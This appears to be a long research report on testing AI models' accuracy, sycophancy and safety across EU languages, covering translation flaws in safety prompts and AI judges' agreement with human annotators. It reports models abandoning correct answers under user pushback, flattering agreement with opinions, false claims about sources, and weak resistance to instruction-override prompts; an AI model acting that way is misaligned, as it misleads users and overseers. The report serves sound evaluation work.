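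Ten of the models also wrote free answers, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 5. The share scoring below 3 was 10.3% in English and 17.4% across German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. Counting refusals would not have revealed this gap, because GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-5.4 scored about as well in Thai, Swahili and Zulu as in the six languages with more data. That is encouraging for people asking health questions in Lithuanian, but only a test in Lithuanian could confirm that the result holds there.

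There is less evidence on invented content. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) trained classifiers to detect it in 30 European languages but reported results for only English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The smallest of their five models invented content in up to 60% of its answers, with the worst results in Icelandic. The larger models generally did better. The study's clearest language difference therefore involves Icelandic, which is not an official EU language.

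Chatbots can be more accurate in other EU languages than in English. The Social Science Research Council reports on an audit of chatbots in seven languages by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The failure rate on news questions was 34% in French, 39% in Italian, 43% in both English and German, and 48% in Spanish. NewsGuard attributes its worst results, in Russian and Chinese, to low-quality sources and state-controlled narratives in those languages. The accuracy of a chatbot that searches the web depends partly on what people have published in the language it is using.

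### Election information

Election audits need careful design because voting rules differ between countries. In 2024, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, tested four chatbots before the European Parliament elections. Nordot reported that the test used 400 questions in ten languages about voting in ten EU countries. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* states that accuracy had varied greatly between EU languages. However, if the testers asked about each country in its own language, a poor result in one language could mean that the country's rules are complicated or hard to find online.

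*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), avoids this problem because the election rules it covers are the same whichever language the voter uses. The audit covers US elections, but its design would also work in Europe. ISD put 20 prompts for each of ten states to six models, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. The models did worse in Spanish, and ISD suggests that one reason is the smaller number of Spanish sources. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* (2024) reported a similar pattern for most of the models in an earlier test.

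An assistant can cite different sources in different languages even when the facts it gives are the same. MJRC's *AI Information Map* tested ten assistants on the same 20 questions about Hungary in Hungarian and English, with many phrasings of each. Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of the citations in answers to questions in Hungarian and 3.7% in answers to questions in English. The project did not check accuracy, so it cannot show which answers were better. Its results suggest that English-language tests of a chatbot with web search check different sources from those a Hungarian user will get.

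Refusals also make it harder to compare accuracy across languages. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) tested Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages around the 2024 European and US elections and found that refusals were highly inconsistent across languages. A chatbot that refuses most election questions in Polish will make few false statements in Polish, so an audit should report the share of questions answered as well as the share answered correctly.

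Some audits do not compare languages. In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* (Simon), the campaign group Liberties reports that ChatGPT and Gemini often failed to match a voter's views to the right party in Hungary's 2026 election. GMX reports that 96% of the answers mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot. These failures are serious, but they cannot show a language gap without the same test in another language. Identical prompts also produced different answers, so tests of factual consistency need a baseline of repeated runs, as refusal tests do.

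### Flattery under pressure

In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) distinguished sycophancy from ignorance. They asked a model a multiple-choice question without pressure, then objected to its answer without suggesting another, for example by writing that most people disagreed. They counted it as true sycophancy if the model changed an answer that had been right.

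The study covered six languages, three of them official in the EU, with 100 questions per language from each of two datasets. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Model | English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.6% | 23.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.3% | 46.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.3% | 45.9% | 30.0% |

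Every model gave way more often in English than in the other two languages. With so few questions, the differences for GPT-5.4 mini and Llama could be due to chance, but the difference between English and Spanish for Qwen is too large for that. Qwen was also most accurate in English, so greater accuracy did not stop it from giving way. On the other dataset, a general knowledge exam, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen again gave way most often in English, while Llama did so slightly more often in Spanish.

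Llama changed its answer after an objection in about 65% of all TruthfulQA trials, but most of the answers it changed had been wrong to start with. Pokharel and Agrawal call this "uninformed deference". The objection did not suggest a particular answer, so some of the changes may have been corrections, which a test would wrongly penalise if it counted every change as flattery.

Agreement with opinions is harder to interpret. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, tested three older models on 353 opinions about topics such as climate change and feminism. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 43% of them in French, 35% in Spanish, 11% in English and 2% in Portuguese. But the prompts attributed each opinion to a friend of the user and did not also test the opposite opinion, so a model that agrees that the climate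 is changing may just be right. To show flattery, researchers would have to find that the model agrees with whichever side the user takes.

The broadest study, *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026), covers 38 languages. It gave six open models leading questions, each with two prepared replies, one that agreed and one that did not, and measured which reply each model assigned a higher probability. Mistral 7B assigned the agreeing reply a higher probability 28% of the time in high-resource languages and 53% in low-resource ones. However, the nine official EU languages in the study are all in the high-resource group, and the low-resource group consists mainly of South Asian languages such as Hindi and Tamil, so the 53% should not be read as an estimate for Latvian.

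### One question in 24 languages

Suppose a tester asks in all 24 languages what year the Maastricht Treaty entered into force. The correct answer is 1993, but 1992 is an easy mistake because governments signed the treaty that year. A year is a convenient answer to check because it is the same in every language.

Accuracy is the share of languages in which the model answers correctly. Agreement is the share of language pairs in which its two answers match. The 24 languages form 276 pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2). The table gives the scores of three invented models.

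| Model | Answers | Accuracy | Agreement | Pairs that agree on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1993 in 20 languages, 1992 in 4 | 83% | 71% | 69% |
| B | 1992 in all 24 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C | 1993 in 4 languages, 1992 in 20 | 17% | 71% | 2% |

For model A, the 20 correct languages form 190 matching pairs and the four wrong ones form six, so 196 of the 276 pairs agree. Model C has the same agreement score, but it is correct in only four languages and wrong in 20. Model B gives the same wrong answer in all 24 languages, so a provider that reported only agreement could present it as its best model. Training a model to give the same answer in every language could make it less accurate if it settles on a wrong answer.

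A real test needs hundreds of questions and a check of whether the model gets the same ones right in each language. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) divides the number of questions a model answers correctly in both of two languages by the number it answers correctly in at least one. Questions it gets wrong in both languages don't count. The best models scored 0.46. If a model got 30 of 100 questions right in each language, a score of 0.46 would mean that only about 19 were the same questions. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) uses a measure of the same type, the Jaccard index, for all 136 pairs of 17 languages.

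Longer answers are harder to compare. *Found in Translation* (2025) translates each answer into English and checks it against the model's English answer. This measures agreement with the English answer rather than truth, so a correct Finnish answer would lose points whenever the English one was false.

"I don't know" should be recorded separately, because it is not a correct answer but is more honest than a made-up one. Answer formatting can also distort scores. In the MultiLoKo test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 4.8% on the English questions because the scoring software could not read its answers.

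### Are local questions comparable?

A question about the Maastricht Treaty is equally relevant across the EU, but people also ask about their own country's tax offices, singers and school holidays. Scores on these local questions may not be comparable between languages. If a model correctly answers 40% of the Danish questions about Denmark and 30% of the Slovak questions about Slovakia, the Slovak questions may just be harder.

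The objection is sound, and Hupkes and Bogoychev provide an example. Native speakers of 31 languages wrote 500 questions per language about locally relevant topics. The second-highest average score was in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, and the researchers suspect its questions were easier.

When the researchers replaced local questions with translated English ones, individual models' scores in some languages moved by as much as 22 points. A translated test can therefore give a poor estimate of how well a model answers the questions people in a country ask.

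The solution is to report two results, one from a common set of facts and one from a local set. The common set has the same facts in every language, which allows direct comparisons. *PolyFact* (2026) uses matched facts in 12 languages, five of them official in the EU. The local set shows whether the model meets a minimum standard on matters that concern a particular country, and its score should not be used to rank languages.

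One fair way to compare languages on local questions is to ask the same question, for example about Slovakia, in both Slovak and English, so that its difficulty stays the same. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about six points higher on average in the local language than in English, and GPT-4o about three points higher. English results can therefore underestimate a model's performance on local facts as well as overestimate it.

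### Where the evidence is missing

The table shows the official EU languages that each study covers and what it can compare.

| Study | Official EU languages | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, news | Czech, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Italian, Lithuanian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish | Products |
| Ahmad and colleagues, true and false claims | English, German, Polish, Portuguese | Languages and models |
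| *PolyFact*, factual recall | Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hungarian, Portuguese, Spanish | Languages and training methods |
| *HealMed*, medicine | English, German, Portuguese, Spanish | Languages and models |
| Thoresen and Smart, invented content | Danish, English, German | Languages and models |
| ISD, US elections | English, Spanish | Languages and products |
| Pokharel and Agrawal, flattery | English, French, Spanish | Languages and models |
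| Aldahlawi and colleagues, agreement | English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | Languages and models |
| Shah and colleagues, flattery | Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish | Groups of languages and models |

Bulgarian, Croatian, Estonian, Irish, Latvian, Maltese, Romanian, Slovak and Slovenian appear in none of these studies, though test material exists for some of them. MultiLoKo includes Romanian, and the EU20 suite has a machine-translated version of TruthfulQA in 20 official languages, but not in Croatian, Irish or Maltese. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) examines the suite's quality. TruthfulQA is a limited guide even in the languages the suite covers, because its questions focus on misconceptions common among English speakers. The dialogue games of Hakimov and colleagues cover all 24 languages but do not test honesty.

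The evidence on flattery covers only the nine high-resource EU languages, and only English, French and Spanish have results on how models respond when a user objects to a correct answer.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns false claims about what the model did, which no published study seems to have compared across EU languages. The closest evidence is from the EBU study, where 54% of Gemini's answers contained wrong or unverifiable claims about their sources, such as attributing information to a broadcaster without linking to it, compared with at most 4% for the other assistants. The study does not break these figures down by language.

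A tester could ask a model to look something up, make the search tool fail, and compare the model's answer with the log. This would be one of the easier honesty tests to extend to all 24 languages, because the log records whether the search succeeded, whatever language the model answers in. To check an answer in Latvian, for example, the tester would need a Latvian speaker but not an expert on the subject.

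## How does translating the test prompts distort the result?

Most multilingual safety tests use prompts translated from English. Translation errors can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, and errors in 3% of the prompts can create a gap of more than two percentage points. In the 24-language study, two of the 19 "harmful" prompts that GPT-4o answered in Latvian had become harmless in translation. Native speakers can catch many of these errors, but even perfect translations cover only requests that someone thought of in English. A provider therefore also needs prompts written from scratch by speakers of each language.

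### Five ways a translated prompt can mislead

| What happens to the prompt | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| It loses its harmful meaning | "Hot-wire a car" becomes "warm a car" | Depends on the judge: less safe if every answer counts as a failure, slightly safer if only harmful content does |
| It becomes unintelligible | Half of the sentence is missing | Safer, because the model cannot give a useful harmful answer |
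| It sounds unnatural | A threat in slang becomes polite and formal | Either way |
| It keeps foreign names or terms | A Thai prompt mentions the FBI | Less safe if the model misses the point of the term, safer if it recognises a test and takes more care |
| It refers to law or customs that do not apply | A Slovak prompt asks about US tax rules | Usually safer, because local harms go untested, but less safe if the request is legal locally |

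In the first row, the effect depends on how the judge scores answers, because a good model should answer a harmless prompt. If the judge counts any answer to a supposedly harmful prompt as a failure, it records a false failure. If it checks the answer for harmful content, it finds none and records a pass, which slightly inflates the model's score because the prompt no longer tests anything.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, measured how much such errors matter. They gave the 315 requests in MultiJail to 61 configurations of commercial models, ten times each, in ten languages that included English and Italian. They then fitted this model:

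P(safe answer) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

Here θ is how safe the AI model is overall, and δ is how much that changes in a given language. The prompt has difficulty β in English, and γ is the general difficulty of the language. The factor α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and τ is the remaining difficulty specific to one prompt in one language. A mistranslation that makes models look less safe should produce a high τ.

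Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The average τ was 0.58 for bad translations and 0.13 for good ones. Six severe mistranslations, including the "warm a car" example, were among the 50 prompts with the most extreme τ, compared with about two expected by chance. Mistranslation therefore produced some of the most extreme results, but it didn't cause most of the differences between languages, since translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

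Models' failure to understand the prompts had little effect in the same study. The researchers looked for it in xAI's Grok models, the only family where it seemed likely to explain safe answers, and found it in 2.2% of responses. It could matter more for a small open model tested in Maltese.

The evidence on unnatural wording and foreign terms is weaker. Speakers examined 30 accurate translations with extreme τ and found a cultural or conceptual problem in 12, such as references to US social security numbers. Five of the 12 seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the English. Models looked less safe on these prompts, but the researchers had picked the prompts for that reason, so they can't be used to estimate how often such wording makes a model look safer. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models produced more toxic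 output in response to naturally occurring text than to translated text, which suggests that translation can make a model look safer.

### How two prompts in Latvian change a rate

All 19 Latvian prompts come from GPT-4o. Kanepajs and colleagues report no similar check for the other four models or for any other language. One of the two faulty prompts originally asked for ways to take advantage of marginalised groups in business. Google Translate turned this into a Latvian question about using the advantages of such groups, and GPT-4o recommended hiring a diverse workforce. The AI judge had instructions to accept any answer that stayed on topic, so it counted this sensible advice as a harmful answer.

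Removing the two faulty prompts lowers GPT-4o's measured failure rate in Latvian from 7.4% to 6.7% (17 out of 254). The study's fitted rate for English is 3.6%, so the correction would shrink the gap between Latvian and English from about 3.8 points to 3.1. With only 19 prompts, the true share of false failures in Latvian could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 33%.

The general effect follows from a short formula. If a share f of the prompts has lost its harmful meaning, the model answers a share a of those, and its true harmful-answer rate is h, then a judge that counts every answer will report:

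Measured rate = (1 − f) × h + f × a

The table applies this formula to an invented model with a harmful-answer rate of 5% in English. The last row applies it to unintelligible prompts, which never receive a harmful answer.

| Flaw in the Latvian prompts | True Latvian rate | Measured rate | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% have become harmless, the model answers 90% of these, and every answer counts | 5% | 7.55% | 0 | +2.55 points |
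| The same, but only harmful content counts | 5% | 4.85% | 0 | −0.15 points |
| 25% have become unintelligible | 7% | 5.25% | +2 points | +0.25 points |

In the first row, a model that is equally safe across languages would fail a test with a two-point margin. In the last row, a real gap almost disappears. It takes far fewer translation errors to create a false gap than to hide a real one, because a prompt made harmless by translation counts as a full failure when the model answers it, whereas an unintelligible prompt only removes a 7% chance of failure.

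The formula also gives a reason to doubt the main finding of the 24-language study. All five models received the same translations, but a model that refuses many harmless requests will also refuse many prompts that mistranslation has made harmless. The two models with a clear trend, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, also had the lowest over-refusal rates, at 37% and 39%. If Google Translate made more errors in smaller languages, those errors could produce this pattern even if each model were equally safe in all 24 languages.

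Translation errors probably don't explain the whole trend. In Latvian they account for about a fifth of the gap. To explain GPT-4o's gap of more than nine points in Maltese, errors would need to have made about 16% of the Maltese prompts harmless, assuming the model answered those prompts as often as it answered the study's harmless ones. But nobody has reported checking the Maltese or Irish prompts, and the trend depends heavily on those two languages.

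### How better translations change scores

Tests of ability provide most of the evidence, because they have answer keys. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 250 school maths problems that professionals had translated from English into ten languages. GPT-5 first scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Using software that could read French number formats raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. The English score also rose by two points, which left a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

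Their method would be dangerous in a safety test. When most strong models failed a question, the researchers had an AI model retranslate it, and they repeated this or reworded the question until models could solve it. This is defensible in maths, where the right answer is known, but a provider that kept rewriting harmful prompts until its model refused them would remove real failures along with the false ones.

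A small share of bad translations can cause much of the measured gap between languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents, examined tasks that an agent completed in English but never in another language. Translation defects explained up to 59% of these failures, although they affected at most 6.4% of the dataset. Showing that 94% of the translations are sound therefore does not establish that the language gap is real.

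Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, had AI models write several translations of each question, rank or combine them, and correct the result. Small open models scored higher on these versions than on existing translations, by an average of 3.9 points in Greek, 2.6 in Lithuanian, 2.1 in Romanian, 1.7 in Slovak, 1.6 in Estonian and 1.4 in Bulgarian. The mix of tests differs between languages, so these figures do not show which language had the worst existing translations.

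A careless translation can raise scores by making the test easier. In a fill-in-the-blank question, for example, the gender ending of an adjective can give away the answer. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that machine translation lowered every model's average score compared with human translation, but raised the scores in some languages, occasionally by more than ten points. They conclude that machine translation can be acceptable for comparing models, but urge caution in using it to decide which languages need improvement, which is the closer of the two tasks to testing for a language gap.

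*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* examined EU20, a set of five English tests that were translated into 20 official EU languages with DeepL. The median translation quality, scored automatically from 0 to 1, was about 0.87 to 0.88 in German, Danish and Swedish, 0.82 in Spanish and Slovenian, 0.77 in Greek and Estonian, and 0.75 in Latvian. If a test uses raw machine translation, a poor result in Latvian could therefore reflect the translator's weakness rather than the model's.

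Translation quality depended more on the type of text than on the language. Short science questions translated well, but a set of long sentence-completion questions translated badly, and 3.3% of its items lost their answer options in at least one language. In TruthfulQA, at least two of the three AI reviewers agreed that 15 to 30% of the items, depending on the language, had an accuracy error. They rated about three quarters of these errors as serious enough to impair the meaning.

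### Four ways to build a multilingual test set

| Method | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw machine translation | The 24-language study | Cheap, and every prompt has a match in English | More errors in some languages than in others |
| Translation checked by speakers | XSafety | Matched prompts with fewer errors | Topics still come from English |
| Adaptation to local context | Part of LinguaSafe | Natural wording and local references | Adaptation can change how harmful a prompt is |
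| Native prompts | Part of LinguaSafe | Closest to what local users write | No matched prompt in English |

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that professionals proofread XSafety's machine translations twice, and that more than 99% of a random 10% sample then passed inspection. Human involvement does not guarantee such results. MultiJail's translations supposedly came from native speakers, but raters in Zhang and colleagues' study found notable problems in 11% of them.

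The English originals can be faulty too. An AI model rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Such flaws affect every language, so they distort a check against a fixed minimum safety level more than a comparison between languages.

Adaptation, also called transcreation, replaces names, currencies and idioms with local ones while keeping the purpose of the request. Neuwinger and colleagues did this in 60 languages and required the prompts to keep their harmful intent through both translation and localisation. The recent locally grounded benchmarks they cite cover Indonesian, Southeast Asian and African settings, not European ones.

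### LinguaSafe

LinguaSafe has about 45,000 items, which include translated, adapted and native material. Three of its 12 languages are official EU languages: English, Czech and Hungarian. The others are Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Korean, Malay, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese.

The native items come from web datasets, forums, social media and searches by native speakers. Two guard models then selected the harmful ones, so Hungarian text that neither guard recognised as harmful would not reach the test.

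Google Translate or a language model wrote the first version of each adapted item. An AI model then listed the errors and scored whether the prompt still tested the same risk. Low-scoring prompts were rewritten, and people then reviewed the results. In samples of 500 items per language, the full process cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. There are no such figures for Czech or Hungarian.

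The instructions allowed the adapted prompt to be more harmful than the original but never less. This prevents softening, but it could also make prompts more blatant and easier to refuse. A model could then look safer in the adapted languages than in English.

Each item belongs to one of 23 types of harm and has one of four severity levels, the lowest of which is for harmless requests that look risky. In the first part of the test, the model picks out the unsafe prompts from a list of five. In the second, it answers prompts, and software and guard models check its answers for refusals and unsafe content. The "vulnerability score", where lower is better, combines the two parts, so it is not the rate of harmful answers.

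| Model | English | Czech | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 14.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 16.2 | 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.4 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26.6 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.7 | 33.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6 | 29.9 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.7 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| Phi-4 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 36.6 | 34.3 |

All nine models did worse in Czech than in English, and seven did worse in Hungarian. Claude and GPT-4o did worse in Hungarian than in any of the other 11 languages, scoring about twice as high as in English (higher is worse). The amount of web text in each language cannot explain this, since both models did better in Bengali, which has much less web text than Hungarian. Claude's scores should be treated with some caution because they average 15.5 across languages but 12.0 across topics, and the paper describes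 the two averages as the same.

The Hungarian result could reflect a real weakness that translated tests had missed, or the Hungarian items could be harder. LinguaSafe's results cannot show which, because its native prompts have no matched versions in other languages and its main tables do not separate native from translated prompts. Ning and colleagues also found that Claude had both low scores and high over-refusal in Arabic and Thai.

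### What the quality checks miss

Back-translation means translating the prompt back into English and comparing it with the original. This reveals plain errors, such as a German maths question that had lost the word "not". But it can also hide an error if the second translation happens to restore the original meaning. A native speaker translated the key verb in the faulty Latvian prompt as "using". When Google Translate put GPT-4o's answer into English, it translated a noun formed from the same verb as "exploiting". If it had translated the verb in the prompt that way too, the harmful meaning would have reappeared in English and the reviewer would have seen nothing wrong.

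Automatic scores such as COMET estimate translation quality from patterns in human ratings. They can rank thousands of prompts for review, but a translation can score well even if one wrong word has removed the harm from the prompt. Style may also affect the scores. In five languages, the metric used in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* gave DeepL's version of a knowledge exam a higher score than one that people had edited. Friedrich and colleagues used one metric to choose between translations and another to validate the choice, which is sensible because translations chosen for their high scores on a metric will score well on it again.

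*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used two AI models as judges to check whether each translated request kept the same action, target and constraints. The judges approved between 86.5% and 100% of the translations, but an AI judge may be weakest in the same languages as the translator. The study also repeated the test with another translator, which is an easy way to see whether the result depends on the translation system.

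Having speakers of each language review the translations is the best check on both meaning and naturalness, but small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Upadhyaya and Sikdar had 100 random prompts proofread in each language, and agreement averaged about 97%. Three errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 8.5%.

The Latvian check covered only prompts that GPT-4o had answered, so it could find false failures but not prompts so garbled that the model had no chance to fail. A fairer check would cover every prompt whose result differs between English and the other language, in either direction, plus a random sample of the rest. The speakers reviewing the prompts should not see the model's answers, so that they judge only the prompt.

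### Combining translated and native prompts

Translated prompts work well for testing the parity standard, because the request is the same in each language. Native prompts are better for testing the absolute floor, because they show how the model handles the slang, scams and prejudices that users in a particular country encounter. Like local factual questions, native prompts can't be used to rank languages, because one language's set may be harder than another's.

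Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Translation?* that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact, while others distort or disappear. They consider translated tests necessary but not sufficient. According to Zhang and colleagues, no existing dataset is at once fully native, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous prompts. Until one exists, a provider needs both translated and native test sets and should report their results separately.

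A tester can separate the true gap between two languages from the effect of translation by translating prompts in both directions. Suppose the true rate is G points higher in Slovak than in English, and translating a prompt in either direction adds t points to the measured rate. English prompts translated into Slovak will show a gap of G + t. Slovak prompts translated into English will show a gap of G − t, because the translation error is now in the English prompts. If the first gap is 4 points and the second is 1, then G is 2.5 and t is 1.5.

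This assumes that translation distorts the prompts equally in both directions and that the true gap is the same for both sets of topics. Neither is likely to be exactly true, since translation systems often work better into English than out of it, and a model may be weaker on Slovak topics. Still, if the model does worse in Slovak in both tests, translation alone is unlikely to be the cause.

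## Can an AI judge score answers in every language?

An AI judge can score answers in many languages, but it makes more mistakes in some than in others, and those mistakes can make a gap between languages appear where there is none, or hide a real one. In a joint test by government AI institutes, the judge and human annotators disagreed on 8.3% of labels in French and 18.9% in Japanese. French and English were the only official EU languages in that test. A provider therefore needs to measure the judge's errors in each language against answers that people have labelled, and correct the results for those errors.

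### How testers use and check a judge

The main reason to use an AI judge is that there are often too many answers for people to label easily. The 39 models tested on M-ALERT, for example, produced roughly 2.9 million answers. A person labelling one answer a minute for eight hours a day would need about 24 working years to finish.

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a special prompt. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) divides such a prompt into three parts: a role ("evaluate the answers to these questions"), a rubric that explains the labels, and a format for the output. The tester adds the question and the answer, and the judge returns a label, often with a short reason. The instructions are normally in English, whatever the language of the answer.

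Testers check the judge by asking people to label some of the same answers. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 answers using guidelines that mirrored the judge's prompt, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels.

If we treat the human labels as correct, we can measure the judge's errors using its sensitivity, which is the share of harmful answers it labels harmful, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless answers it labels harmless.

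Many studies report only raw agreement, the share of answers on which judge and humans gave the same label. This can be very misleading when harm is rare. If 2% of answers are harmful, a judge that labels everything harmless agrees with people 98% of the time and catches nothing. Kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the annotators would match if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what a judge that labels every answer harmless would get. In *IndicSafe*, the kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64.

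### The joint test by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government AI institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members, including the EU, France and the United States. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that nine of these members, including the EU, ran under Singapore's leadership.

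The test aimed to develop a common method for multilingual safety testing and to find out how well an AI judge performs compared with people. It covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts using both machine and human translation, and native speakers checked the translations. Some languages, such as Farsi and Cantonese, had only part of the set.

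Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered the prompts. A third model, which the report does not name, judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then labelled the answers, and their labels overrode the model's when they differed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report does not specify which score belongs to which model. Results were slightly weaker outside English, but every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Results were weakest for attempts to override instructions, where only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one model.

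Privacy was an exception. Both models did worse there in English than in other languages, by about 8% for one and 14% for the other compared with the best language. An average can hide such differences. Overall results in French, for example, were within about one point of English, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on attempts to override instructions.

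### Where the judge and the annotators disagreed

| Language | Disagreement between judge and humans |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The French figure is less worrying than it looks. The French institute reports that the judge and the annotators agreed in 97% of cases on whether an answer was acceptable. They disagreed more often on whether an answer was a refusal, in about 8% of cases on two of the three prompt sets. Such mistakes distort the refusal rate but not the harmful-answer rate.

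The Japanese institute published full counts for 400 answers from each model, from which the other figures in this table follow.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 37% |
| Specificity | 100% | 100% |
| Raw agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

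The judge missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and almost two thirds of the second's. Raw agreement with the annotators was still higher for the second model because it gave fewer unacceptable answers. A provider that relied on the judge alone would have reported rates of unacceptable answers of 10% and 3%, while the annotators found 20% and 7.5%.

On this prompt set, 62% of the answers were in English, so the judge's ability in Japanese is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Japanese team also used its own scale of harm, so its annotators may have been stricter than those elsewhere.

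In all the languages, the most common reason the judge and the annotator disagreed was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it was suitable for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair must be in and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the annotator rejected it because the detail and tone seemed to encourage the test.

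Some mistakes did depend on language. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer. The models often gave an explanation first, perhaps because a blunt refusal would seem impolite. In Kiswahili, the judge labelled an answer that began "Sorry, I can't" as not a refusal.

The human labels were not fully consistent either. The Cantonese annotator accepted an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure because it carried a warning. This followed the guidelines, but the annotator called the rule "questionable". Annotators in other languages rejected such answers. The low disagreement between the AI judge and the annotator in Cantonese may therefore partly mean that both applied the same lenient rule. In Korean, four reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

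### The test's limits and its sequel

Vij and colleagues note that they tested only two models, based their results on a single run per language, and had few annotators, with one each for Farsi and Telugu. They also note that some translated prompts still contained foreign names or cultural references.

The Japanese team notes that annotators could see the judge's labels while they worked. This may have pulled their labels towards the judge's, in which case the annotators and the judge would really disagree more often than the table shows. It may also help explain why the judge raised no false alarms on 689 acceptable Japanese answers.

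The network's next exercise tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay, and French and English were again the only official EU languages.

The institutes changed the method in response to the first test. They used two judges instead of one and kept the judges' labels out of the main annotation sheet, although annotators could still consult them. They also translated the judges' instructions into each task's language and recorded separately whether an answer was in the right language, comprehensible and free of invented content.

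The judges disagreed with human annotators much more often than in the first test. Depending on the language, the disagreement rate ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other, a smaller model that officially supports only English. The judges were mostly too lenient, for example passing an agent that had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the annotators. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the increase does not show that judges have become worse. Judging a long series of actions is probably harder than judging one answer.

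The network has since issued guidance in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Does a judge give the same label in every language?

Fu and Liu measured consistency rather than accuracy by checking whether five models gave the same verdict on the same content in different languages. The study covered 25 languages, ten of them official in the EU, and five tasks such as reading comprehension and summarising. They report an average agreement (kappa) of about 0.3, though the yes-or-no results in their main table average only 0.24. Consistency was lowest in languages with little data, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

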